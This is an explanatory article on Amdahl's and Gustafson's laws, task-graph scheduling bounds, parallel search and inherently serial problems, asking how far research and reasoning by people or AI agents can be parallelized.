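# Amdahl's and Gustafson's Laws Applied to Thinking and Research: How Much Cognition Can Run in Parallel

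## The two laws and the question they answer

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are two formulas in computer science for the gain from putting many processors on one job. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the argument behind the first. Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, set out the second in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). The two seem to conflict. Under Amdahl's formula, a small amount of work that must be done in sequence soon makes extra processors nearly useless, while under Gustafson's, a thousand processors can do close to a thousand times as much work as one. Neither formula is specific to computers, so people also apply them to mathematicians, laboratories and copies of an AI model. Which one fits thinking better depends a good deal on what one wants from it.

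Both formulas use two quantities, the speedup and the serial fraction. The speedup is the time a job takes with one worker divided by the time it takes with many, so a job that takes ten hours alone and two hours with help has a speedup of five. The serial fraction is the share of the job's running time spent on steps the workers cannot divide among themselves, usually because each step needs the result of the one before. Timing one worker and timing the whole team give very different values for this fraction.

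### Amdahl's law: the same job, sooner

Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time, and let s be the serial fraction on that one worker. The remaining 1 − s divides evenly among N workers. The serial part still takes s, the rest now takes (1 − s)/N, and dividing the old running time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and S approaches 1/s. A job with 5% serial time on one worker can therefore never run more than 20 times faster. Ten workers give a speedup of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8, and 1,024 give about 19.6, so the last 924 workers add less than three. Computer scientists call S fixed-size speedup, or strong scaling, because the job stays the same size as workers are added.

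In a paper with no equations, Amdahl argued against a claim people had been making for over a decade, that the single computer had reached its limits and only linking many computers together would bring real advances. His main evidence was that data-management "housekeeping" made up about 40% of the instructions computers executed, a share that had barely changed in ten years. A dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20%, limiting the speedup to five times (1/0.2), while cutting it to a third would allow about seven and a half. Amdahl therefore put the ceiling at five to seven times from housekeeping alone. The irregular boundaries and uneven interiors of real physical problems would lower it further.

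Amdahl also had a rival product to defend, the single-processor machine. By the cost statistics of the day, doubling the hardware inside a single machine gave four times the performance. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance. These figures describe the computers of the 1960s and are now out of date. The algebra still holds, but it doesn't determine the size of s.

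### Gustafson's law: a bigger job, by the same deadline

Two decades later, Amdahl's law had become a standard reason to doubt machines with hundreds or thousands of processors. Gustafson called this doubt a "mental block" after programs at Sandia had shown speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size, but Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research uses a bigger machine that way. Scientists who get more processors refine the grid of their simulation or add time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. So it is more realistic to hold the running time constant and let the job grow.

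The derivation starts from the parallel run. Suppose N workers finish in one unit of time, and let s′ be the serial fraction of that run, measured on the many workers. For the remaining 1 − s′ all N workers are busy. One worker doing the same enlarged job would need s′ for the serial part and (1 − s′)N for everything else, so

S = s′ + (1 − s′)N

Gustafson credits the formula to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia. With s′ at 5% and 1,024 workers, it gives a scaled speedup (also called weak scaling) of about 973, meaning that about 973 times as much work gets done in the same time. The speedup grows linearly with N, without limit.

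The straight line depends on an empirical claim that Gustafson offers as a first approximation, that only the parallel part of a job grows when the job grows. Loading the program and reading the input take as long for a fine grid as for a coarse one. If the serial part grew by the same factor as the parallel part, the serial fraction s would stay the same and Amdahl's ceiling would apply again.

### Why the two formulas agree

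The speedups of 19.6 and 973 are consistent because "5% serial" describes a different job in each case. In Gustafson's case, the serial part takes 0.05 units of time, and one worker would need 972.85 units to do the whole enlarged job. The serial fraction on one worker is therefore 0.05/972.85, or about 0.005%. With that fraction and 1,024 workers, Amdahl's formula also gives 973. In general, s = s′ / (s′ + (1 − s′)N). Some early press coverage of the Sandia results nevertheless suggested that Amdahl's law had been overturned.

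| Workers | Fixed-size speedup, 5% serial on one worker | Scaled speedup, 5% serial on the many workers | Serial fraction of the enlarged job on one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 0.52% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 | 0.053% |
| 1,024 | 19.6 | 973 | 0.005% |

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, works through a smaller case. A program takes ten seconds on ten processors, and six of those seconds are serial. With a serial fraction of 60%, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6 and Gustafson's gives 4.6. But one processor would have needed 46 seconds (six serial, plus four times ten), so the serial fraction on one processor is 6/46, or about 13%. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. Shi concludes that the two formulas express the same law, and that Gustafson was wrong to present the Sandia results as an exception to it.

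Shi is right about the algebra, but that doesn't refute Gustafson's point, because algebra can't settle whether people with a bigger machine keep the old job or take on a larger one. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) rewrites Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form, with a parallel fraction that rises as the machine grows. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, treats the two speedups as measures of two goals: solving a fixed problem faster, and solving the largest problem that fits into a fixed time. The fixed-size speedup is the one to use for estimating how soon a given job will be finished, and the scaled speedup is for estimating how much will be done by a deadline.

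Denning cautions that doing more work does not mean solving a proportionally bigger problem. If a method takes n² operations on a problem of size n, a problem twice as large needs four times as many processors. A scaled speedup of 973 measures the steps carried out, not their value.

### One theorem sooner, or more theorems in a year

Suppose a theorem would take one mathematician 100 days to prove, and 60 of those days go to a chain of lemmas that each depend on the one before. Colleagues can share the other 40 days of work, which consists of checking cases and searching the literature. The proof still takes at least 60 days no matter how many colleagues join, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.67. Now suppose ten mathematicians each work on a different, unrelated theorem of the same kind. Together they finish ten proofs in 100 days, when one mathematician would have finished one. The scaled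 speedup is ten, but each proof still takes 100 days.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast with Sudoku puzzles. A batch of easy puzzles, whose blanks can be filled in independently, may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle in which each blank depends on the others. Extra processors speed up the easy batch but do little for the hard puzzle. Total effort alone is therefore not enough to predict how far a piece of thinking can be spread across a team.

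Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies both laws to people working with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In Liang's model, the agents are the processors, and the serial fraction is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. A novel task then obeys Amdahl's law, with human judgement as the serial part. Gustafson's law applies when people use agents to get through more routine problems in the same time. Liang assumes, rather than finds, that the serial steps need human judgement, and the arithmetic would be the same if an AI system took them.

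The mathematicians' tenfold gain also depends on the theorems being unrelated. If the second theorem uses the first and the third uses the second, ten mathematicians can't start on all ten at once, and the year's output falls back towards Amdahl's limit. Gustafson's scientists could always create more parallel work by refining the grid, but a research field needs enough worthwhile, independent problems, and the number of those varies by field.

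### More workers and faster workers

Neither formula has a term for how fast each worker goes. If every worker becomes v times as fast, the serial part shrinks along with the rest, and the fixed-size speedup is multiplied by v. In the earlier example of a job with 5% serial time on one worker, going from 1,024 workers to 2,048 raises the speedup from 19.6 to 19.8, while doubling the speed of the original 1,024 raises it to 39.3.

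Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, worked out what this means for a chip designer with a fixed amount of hardware. They assumed that a processor core's hardware needs grow faster than its speed, so a core three times as fast as a basic one uses nine units of hardware instead of one. With 1,024 units and a program in which 99% of the running time on one basic core can be parallelized, a chip made only of basic cores reaches a speedup of 91. A chip that uses some of the units for one fast core and the rest for basic cores reaches 531. The fast core adds less speed per unit of hardware than the basic cores do, but it shortens the serial part of the program, when all the other cores would sit idle.

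In research, the same distinction applies between a larger staff and a faster one. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more computing power lets AI researchers run more experiments side by side, but shortening any one experiment takes something like faster chips. A comment under the post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) gives a rough comparison of the two. If the penalty for working in parallel is harsh, so that N times as many workers achieve only N^0.4 times as much, 50 times as many workers are worth about as much as workers five times as fast.

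Customers of AI companies can already buy either. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a documentation page from November 2026, offers the same model at up to 2.5 times the speed for a higher price per token (a word or part of a word, the unit of text a language model reads and writes). OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same speedup. Anthropic recommends the fast setting for live debugging, where a person is waiting for each answer, and the standard one for batch work. This division makes sense under either law, because speed is worth paying for when somebody needs an answer before taking the next step. The fast setting shortens only the steps the model itself performs, so it doesn't reduce the time a cell culture takes to grow.

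### Where thinking departs from both formulas

Both laws describe a job whose parts someone has already listed and assigned. Hill and Marty note that Amdahl treated the parallel fraction as perfectly divisible, with no overhead. Sandia's programmers could come close to this ideal because they fixed each processor's share of the grid when they designed the program. Denning's counterexample is a program that finds outlines in a picture. If the picture is divided into equal pieces, every processor is busy during the search for edges, but processors whose pieces contain no edges sit idle while the others join edges into shapes. Most thinking is harder to plan than this program. For example, a mathematician often learns which lemmas a theorem needs only by trying to prove it.

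Both laws also leave out communication. Denning gives a formula for the simplest case, in which N workers share a computation of total length A equally and spend a time b exchanging messages. The speedup is A/(A/N + b), which cannot exceed A/b even if the job has no serial steps. In a physical simulation, each processor needs data only from its neighbours on the grid, so b can stay small as the machine grows. The parts of an argument are not laid out on a grid, so a discovery about one part may matter to everyone working on the others.

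Duplicated effort weakens Gustafson's optimistic case the most. As Trammell observes, a factory with twice the inputs can at worst make the same goods twice, which still doubles its output, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. For scaled speedup to carry over to research, the extra workers need different problems, or at least different approaches to the same one. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) list redundant output and agents overwriting one another among the hazards of AI teams. Even when they assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups on highly parallel work were on the whole below Amdahl's bound.

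A change of method can make the gain from adding workers look larger than it is. Shi stresses that both formulas require the single worker and the team to carry out the same total number of steps. Take a crude sorting method whose number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. A list of 1,000 items needs about a million comparisons, while ten piles of 100 need about 10,000 each. Ignoring the merging at the end, ten workers with a pile apiece finish roughly a hundred times sooner. But a single worker who made the same ten piles would finish about ten times sooner, so only the remaining factor of ten comes from the extra workers. Thinkers change methods all the time. A larger group may happen on a shorter proof, and the time saved would then owe as much to the new proof as to the number of people, but no one could separate the two effects from the finishing date alone.

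All of this makes the serial fraction hard to measure even for ordinary programs. Shi notes that timing a real run counts messages and waiting as part of the serial time. Counting instructions leaves them out and may predict speedups that no experiment matches. It also can't be done for a proof that nobody has found yet.

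## Measuring a chain of dependent steps

Amdahl's formula reduces the structure of a job to one number, the serial fraction. Computer scientists also use a more detailed description, a graph with a point for each task and an arrow from each task to any other whose result it needs. For example, an arrow goes from "analysis" to "experiments" if the analysis needs the experiments' results. The arrows never form a loop, because no task in the loop could start.

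The work, written T₁, is the total time of all the tasks, or how long the job takes one worker. The span, written T∞, is the length of the longest chain of tasks that each depend on the one before, or how long the job takes with unlimited workers. Engineers often call this chain the critical path. Dividing the work by the span gives the average parallelism, T₁/T∞, the largest speedup any number of workers can reach. The MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops* (Chen, 2025) uses a small graph with 18 steps of equal length, nine of them in the longest chain. Its average parallelism is two, so a team of any size could at best halve the time one worker needs.

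### Bounds on the finishing time

Let T_P be the time the job takes P workers. They can do at most P days of work per day, so T_P is at least T₁/P. They also can't finish before the longest chain does, so T_P is at least T∞. T_P is therefore at least the larger of the two, max(T₁/P, T∞).

Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved an upper bound:

T_P ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/P

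To prove Brent's bound, suppose every operation takes one unit of time. Unlimited workers would finish in T∞ rounds of varying size. P workers can split each round into batches of at most P operations. Three workers, for example, do a round of seven operations in three batches, of three, three and one. A round of k operations takes at most (k + P − 1)/P batches, which equals k/P + 1 − 1/P. The rounds together contain T₁ operations, so the k/P terms add up to T₁/P. The remaining terms add up to T∞ − T∞/P, and the sum of the two is Brent's bound.

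Research tasks vary in length, and people don't like to drop one halfway. Graham (1966) had already dealt with that case in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*. Graham assumes that nobody sits idle while there is a task they could start, so whenever someone is idle, every task not yet begun must be waiting for a result. Tracing these waits backwards from the last task to finish gives a chain of tasks, one of which is in progress whenever anybody is idle. The chain lasts at most T∞, and at most P − 1 workers are idle at once, so the total idle time is at most (P − 1)T∞. The team's total time, P × T_P, is the work plus the idle time. Dividing by P gives the same bound on T_P as Brent's.

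*What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* points out that finding the best possible schedule for a graph is computationally intractable. But a team that follows Graham's rule never takes more than twice as long as the best schedule. Chen argues that the best schedule takes at least as long as the larger of T₁/P and T∞, while a team following the rule takes at most their sum.

Graham also showed that the rule doesn't guarantee that an extra worker helps. Suppose a team takes tasks from a list in this order: a three-day task, three two-day tasks, four four-day tasks and a nine-day task. The four-day tasks need the result of the last two-day task, and the nine-day task needs the result of the three-day one. Three people finish on day 12. Four people finish on day 15, because by day 3 all four have started four-day tasks, and the nine-day task has to wait until day 6. Listing the nine-day task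 before the four-day tasks would remove the delay.

### Amdahl's law as the worst case

Amdahl's law describes one particular graph, a serial block of length s followed by work of length 1 − s that divides perfectly. The total work is 1, and the span is s because unlimited workers would do the divisible part in no time. Brent's bound then gives s + (1 − s)/P, and the job takes exactly that long because only one worker is busy during the serial block and all of them are busy afterwards. Dividing the single worker's time, 1, by this gives Amdahl's formula.

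Brent's bound holds for every graph, so any other job with the same work and span finishes at least as soon under Graham's rule. Amdahl's law therefore describes the worst case for a given work and span, where nobody has anything else to do while the chain is in progress.

A research project with 1,000 person-days of tasks and a longest chain of 50 days has an average parallelism of 20. A team of 20 needs between 50 and 97.5 days, depending on how the other tasks depend on the chain. If the other 950 person-days consist of small tasks that don't depend on it, one person can work through the chain while the other 19 do 50 days each, and everyone finishes on day 50. If all the other tasks depend on the chain's final result, 19 people wait for 50 days, and then the whole team takes another 47.5 days to do the remaining 950 person-days of work.

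| People | Shortest possible time (days) | Longest time under Graham's rule (days) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 525 | 1.9 to 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 97.5 | 10.3 to 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 69 | 14.5 to 20 |
| 200 | 50 | 54.8 | 18.3 to 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 51 | 19.6 to 20 |

Going from 20 people to 200 cuts the worst case from 97.5 days to about 55 but saves nothing in the best case. Chen advises programmers who want a near-perfect speedup to have about ten times as much parallelism as processors. For this project, that would mean a team of two, each busy at least 95% of the time. These figures assume that people are interchangeable and lose no time to communication, which Brent explicitly ignores.

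In these terms, Gustafson's law describes jobs whose work grows while the span stays the same. Ten unrelated projects of this kind together contain 10,000 person-days of work but still have a span of 50 days, so the average parallelism rises to 200.

Timing a computer program on different numbers of processors is enough to estimate its work and span without drawing the graph. MIT's *Homework 5* describes a program that takes 100 seconds on 4 processors and 10 seconds on 64. Four processors can do at most 400 seconds of work in 100 seconds, so the work is at most 400 seconds. The span is at most 10 seconds, because no run can be shorter than the span. Putting both timings into Brent's bound shows that the work is at least 370 seconds and the span at least 3.8. A research group could hardly do the same, because it would have to carry out the same project twice, and the second time it would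 already know the answers.

### Adding one arrow

The span can be sensitive to a single dependency. Here is a small project with invented durations:

| Task | Days | Needs the result of |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | nothing |
| Pilot | 15 | question |
| Design | 10 | question |
| Experiments | 30 | design |
| Analysis | 10 | pilot, experiments |
| Writing | 10 | analysis |

The work is 80 days. The longest chain contains every task except the pilot, so the span is 65 days. A second person can run the pilot at the same time, which saves 15 days. If the design also needs the pilot's result, the work is still 80 days, but all six tasks form one chain, so the span is also 80 days and a second person saves nothing. If instead only the experiments need the pilot, perhaps because it tests the equipment, the span is 70 days.

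The answer also depends on how finely the graph divides the tasks. If "experiments" consists of three independent ten-day experiments, the span of the original project is 45 days instead of 65. But dividing tasks further adds work, because somebody has to hand out the pieces. Chen gives formulas for a computer that repeatedly splits a list in half and then processes the pieces. Suppose the list has 1,000 items, and each item and each split takes one unit of time. Splitting down to single items gives about 2,000 units of work and a span of 11. Stopping at batches of ten reduces the work to 1,100 units but lengthens the span to about 17.

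Researchers have drawn the same kind of graph for reasoning. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) prove that a language model using a chain of thought can work through a graph in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, which corresponds to the work. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out and then reads before it answers. A model that instead feeds its internal state back into itself can work through the graph in a number of passes proportional to its depth, which corresponds to the span, but in their construction this model has to grow with the graph. The two quantities also apply to text that models produce, and Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, compare the longest thread of reasoning with the total number of tokens.

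### When nobody knows the graph

Researchers usually know only their next few tasks, but they can still work efficiently, because Graham's rule requires only a list of the tasks that somebody could start today. A team that discovers its task graph as it goes still finishes within twice the best possible time for the graph that emerges, provided that the order of the tasks doesn't affect which new ones turn up. The team can't forecast the finishing date, however, because that would require knowing the work and span of tasks nobody has thought of yet.

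Results can also change the graph. In the version of the small project where the design needs the pilot, suppose each pilot has an even chance of showing that the question was badly posed. The team then needs two attempts on average, and each attempt at the question and the pilot takes 20 days, so the expected span rises from 80 days to 100. A pilot with very clear results could instead shorten the chain by making the experiments unnecessary.

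Even a complete graph describes only one method of solving a problem, and another method may have a much shorter span. Sengupta, Lefohn and Owens, in *A Work-Efficient Step-Efficient Prefix-Sum Algorithm*, give the example of prefix sums, which can be computed in parallel even though the computation seems inherently sequential. The task is to find the running totals of a list, which for the numbers 1 to 8 are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36. The obvious method adds one number at a time, and each addition needs the previous total, so the work and the span are both seven additions.

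Lecture slides from UCSB (the University of California, Santa Barbara) describe a different method. It starts by adding the numbers in pairs, which gives 3, 7, 11 and 15. These four additions don't depend on one another. The same method then gives the running totals of this shorter list, 3, 10, 21 and 36, which are every second running total of the original list. Each of the other totals after the first takes one more addition (3 + 3 = 6, 10 + 5 = 15 and 21 + 7 = 28). The method takes 11 additions in all, but the longest chain of dependent additions has only four. It works because grouping additions differently doesn't change the result.

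For a list of n numbers, the slides give the work as 2n − 1 and the span as 2 log₂ n. With 1,024 numbers, the work is 2,047 steps and the span is 20, while both are 1,023 for the obvious method. One worker is faster with the obvious method, and two workers gain nothing by switching. A hundred workers would need at most about 40 steps with the slides' method.

Brent's main theorem is a similar result for arithmetic. An expression with 1,025 variables and nested brackets can form a chain of 1,024 operations. Brent showed how to rewrite any expression with n variables so that P processors can evaluate it in at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/P steps. For this expression, the limit is about 50 steps with 1,000 processors. With ten processors it is 1,064, which is worse than the original chain, because the rewritten expression can contain up to ten times as many operations. A large team may therefore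 benefit from a method that would be wasteful for one person. But for some problems there is strong theoretical evidence that no such method exists.

### Guessing ahead

People who would otherwise be waiting can start a task before the result it needs has arrived. In the version of the small project where the design needs the pilot, a second person could draw up the design during the pilot, assuming the pilot will succeed. The project then takes 70 days instead of 80 if the pilot succeeds, and still takes 80 if it doesn't, because the team has to repeat the design. With a third person, the team could prepare one design for each of two possible results and be sure of finishing in 70 days, though ten person-days of work would be wasted. The number of workers needed grows quickly as the team works further ahead. Ten yes-or-no results in a row can lead to 1,024 different situations, so getting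 ten results ahead would take about a thousand workers.

Subtask parallelism means splitting a problem into parts that are all needed for the answer. Trial parallelism means trying several routes at once when nobody knows which will work, and stopping as soon as one succeeds. Suppose a searcher has a 1% chance of success each day, and so needs 100 days on average. Ten independent searchers have a combined chance of almost 10% a day, so they need about ten days on average. Their total effort is still about 100 person-days.

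Usually even a lucky searcher needs some minimum time. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out what follows from this. Let x₀ be the minimum and w the average further wait, during which success is equally likely at every moment. Then k searchers take x₀ + w/k on average, so

S = (x₀ + w) / (x₀ + w/k)

If a search takes at least 20 days plus an average further wait of 80, one searcher takes 100 days on average, ten take 28 and a hundred take 20.8. Adding searchers can't bring the time below 20 days, so the speedup can't exceed five. This is Amdahl's law again, where the serial fraction is the minimum's share of one searcher's average time, x₀/(x₀ + w), or 20% here. According to *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024), computer scientists have believed since the 1990s that k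 independent searches can give a k-fold speedup on such problems, but the proof covers only the case without a minimum.

Truchet and colleagues tested their predictions with a program that solves puzzles by randomized search. They ran it at least about 650 times per puzzle on one processor, fitted a curve to the results, and compared the predicted speedups with measurements on up to 256 processors. One puzzle was to place 21 marks on a grid so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance and direction apart. The quickest run took only 0.2% of the average number of steps, so they treated the minimum as zero and predicted a speedup of 256 on 256 processors. They measured 290, but chance could explain the excess because this is an average over just 50 runs. With hundreds of searchers, even a minimum of about 1% of the average can matter a lot. In a puzzle that involved arranging 700 notes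 so that the intervals between neighbours all differ, the quickest run took 1.1% of the average, which limits the speedup to 91. For 256 processors they predicted a speedup of 67 and measured 48.

The gain is smaller if each route takes a fixed time to test. Suppose exactly one of ten routes works and each takes 30 days to test. One researcher testing them in turn needs 165 days on average, while ten researchers testing one each need 30. Ten people therefore give a speedup of 5.5, and an eleventh would add nothing. The ten also have to coordinate, because if each picked a route at random, the chance that at least one picked the right route would be only 65%.

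Trying all ten routes at once also raises the average effort from 165 person-days to 300. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation study, considered when the US Air Force should accept the added cost of parallel development. The case for parallel routes was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very uncertain which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In the ten-route example, the extra 135 person-days bring the answer forward by 135 days, which is worthwhile if a much larger project is waiting for it.

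## Problems that resist being split up

The obvious way to compute running totals is a long chain of additions, but another method shortens the chain. Complexity theorists study how much time or hardware a problem needs under the best possible method. Nearly all of them believe that some problems require a long chain under every method, but nobody has proved it.

### P and NC

Theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, n. A problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. It is in the class NC if many processors working in parallel can solve it in at most a fixed power of log n rounds, with the number of processors also limited to a fixed power of n. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² rounds needs about 400. Every problem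 in NC is also in P, because one processor could carry out all the processors' steps in turn.

Sorting is in NC. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995), the standard textbook on the subject, describes a method that uses n² processors to sort n numbers. To sort 1,000 different numbers, a million processors compare every number with every other in a single round. A number's place in the sorted list depends only on how many others are smaller, and counting those by adding up the results in pairs takes ten more rounds. A single processor with a good method needs only about 10,000 comparisons, so the parallel method does about a hundred times as much work to finish sooner.

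An inherently serial problem is one that is in P but not in NC. One worker can solve it in a reasonable time, but no reasonable number of workers can solve it in very few rounds.

### Evaluating a circuit

The best-known candidate is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a network of logic gates when the inputs are given. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Here is a small circuit with inputs x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1:

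| Round | Gates |
|---|---|
| 1 | A = x AND y = 0; B = y OR z = 1; C = x AND z = 1 |
| 2 | D = A OR C = 1; E = A AND B = 0; F = B AND C = 1 |
| 3 | G = D AND E = 0; H = E OR F = 1 |
| 4 | Output = G OR H = 1 |

The work is nine gates and the span is four. A worker can skip some gates, because an OR gate outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1. Once F is 1, H and the output must also be 1, so A, D, E and G don't matter. But the worker still has to evaluate B, F, H and the output one after another.

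A second worker who wanted to start on round 3 immediately would need the values of D, E and F. There are eight possible combinations, so the worker could prepare an answer for each and pick the right one later. In a larger circuit, a hundred values might pass from the first half to the second, and the worker would have to prepare about 10³⁰ answers.

The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that many processors working together can quickly translate any problem in P into a question about a circuit. Ladner proved this in 1975, and Greenlaw and colleagues give the proof. The proof starts with a program that runs for t steps on a simple computer whose memory is a row of cells. A grid with one row for each step and one column for each cell records the run. The content of a cell depends only on what that cell and its two neighbours held one step earlier, so a small block of gates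 can compute it. About t² copies of the block reproduce the whole run, and because the copies are identical, many processors can lay them out at once. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore speed up every program in P, so the circuit value problem is inherently serial if any problem in P is.

The evidence that no such method exists is mostly that attempts to find one have failed. The best general techniques that Greenlaw and colleagues report turn a computation of T steps into one of about T/log T rounds, or about √T on a more powerful kind of parallel machine. Both need an exponential number of processors. In 1995, programs that automatically parallelize other programs usually achieved speedups of five to ten, and Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no problem that anyone had proved to be inherently serial. Whether such a problem exists is still an open question. Aaronson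 (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that AI settled a famous related question in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. But that result concerns how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require, and it doesn't settle whether P and NC differ.

### Long chains with short cuts

Many tasks that look serial can be split up. Suppose someone wants to know whether a list of 1,024 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Reading along the list and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1 takes 1,024 steps, each of which depends on the one before. But if workers check all the pairs of digits at the same time, then keep combining the results two at a time, they finish in ten rounds.

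The same trick works for a conjuror who shuffles five cups a thousand times. Following the cups by eye takes a thousand steps. Two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle, however, and a worker can figure out the combined shuffle without knowing where any cup was beforehand. Combining them in pairs takes ten rounds. Liu and colleagues, who use a mathematical version of this task, call it serial only in a weaker sense, because the number of rounds still grows with log n. (Even that slow growth matters for a language model, which has a fixed number of layers.)

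Both tasks are examples of a finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Greenlaw and colleagues explain why such machines are easy to run in parallel. One worker runs the first half of the input while others run the second half, with one worker starting from each state the machine might be in at the midpoint. The workers can split each half again in the same way. This works because the first half affects the second only through the state. It also works for programs whose memory grows no faster than log n, but fails for the circuit with a hundred values in the middle.

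The length of a chain of reasoning matters less than how much each part depends on the details of the parts before it. If the second half of a proof uses only the fact that a certain lemma is true, somebody can write it before anyone has proved the lemma. Number theorists have done this for decades with the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It would have been much harder if they had needed the details of a proof.

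A serial procedure is also weak evidence that the problem itself is serial. One example is matching every applicant to a different job they can do. The textbook methods start with a few pairs and repeatedly look for a chain of swaps that makes room for one more. Computational Complexity (2026), a research blog, calls this process "inherently sequential", but the same post describes a newly discovered NC method for the problem. A parallel method that relied on random choices already existed in 1995.

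Sometimes the order of steps comes only from how the problem is stated. Suppose a host goes down an alphabetical list and invites everyone who hasn't quarrelled with somebody already invited. Deciding whether the last person gets an invitation is P-complete, because it can depend on a long chain of earlier decisions. But if the host will accept any guest list that can't be extended without including people who have quarrelled, the problem is in NC. Greenlaw and colleagues advise leaving the order out of a problem if it isn't important. The same advice would apply to a research plan that lists its tasks in an unnecessary order.

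### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Liu and colleagues presented their hypothesis that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps and not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it is in TC, another name for NC, and inherently serial otherwise. They conjecture that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The arguments for the four are different, and some are stronger than others.

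A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell becomes 0 or 1 depending on its own value and its two neighbours', so eight cases define the whole rule. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so a general method for jumping ahead to a later row would also make it possible to jump ahead in any program. Some other automata do allow such jumps. For example, suppose a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Applying this rule once to the two cells 1,024 places to the left and right of a cell gives that cell's value 1,024 steps later.

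A similar argument applies to moving bodies. Billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can simulate any computer, so a method that predicted every such system quickly would also evaluate every circuit quickly. Two bodies orbiting each other are much easier to predict, because astronomers can calculate their positions on a distant date without tracing the orbit day by day.

Assuming that P and NC differ, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about decisions. They construct a game in which an agent sees a circuit and a plain chain of k gates that all output 1. The agent commits to one of the two and picks gates from it. If all the gates it picks output 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked; otherwise it gets nothing. The right first choice depends on whether the circuit has a gate deeper than level k that outputs 1. Kirousis and Spirakis had proved in 1988 that even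 estimating the depth of the deepest such gate to within a constant factor is P-complete.

In the proof, the agent plays many of these games at once, with chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The length at which it starts to prefer the chain gives an estimate of the circuit's depth. An agent that chose in very few rounds and always earned at least some fixed share of the best possible reward would therefore solve a P-complete problem in very few rounds. So settling for approximately good decisions doesn't help, because any fast parallel agent will earn an arbitrarily small share of the best possible reward in some games of this kind.

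The theorem covers games that Liu and colleagues built for the proof. They conjecture that the same difficulty is common elsewhere, and mention an experiment in which an eight-layer neural network controlled a simulated humanoid better than a four-layer network 16 times as wide. This fits the hypothesis, but one comparison can't show that the task is inherently serial. They also point out that slow, serial learning may produce a decision rule that is fast to use.

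The argument about mathematical questions is the weakest of the four. Solving a school word problem means calculating several quantities in order, some of which depend on others. Liu and colleagues note that this resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. But any problem in P can be turned into a circuit, including sorting. Proving that word problems are P-complete requires the reverse, turning any circuit into a word problem. This is probably possible, but the result could be thousands of sentences long and would look nothing like an exam question. If each intermediate result is used in only one later step, the calculation is an ordinary expression, which Brent's method can evaluate in few rounds.

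### From the worst case to ordinary thinking

All these results concern the worst case. A problem is outside NC if every fast parallel method fails on some inputs, and those inputs may be rare or artificial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most cases that come up in practice. Nobody knows how often the problems scientists or planners face resemble the hard cases.

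Approximation also helps with some problems, such as packing objects into as few bins as possible. A common method takes the objects from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room for it. Reproducing exactly this packing is P-complete, but an NC method finds a different packing with the same guarantee of using at most about 22% more bins than necessary. For the host with the alphabetical list, however, no NC method can even estimate the number of guests to within a constant factor unless P equals NC.

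The restriction to a reasonable number of processors also matters, because a team with exponentially many could guess ahead at every intermediate result, though this would help only with small problems.

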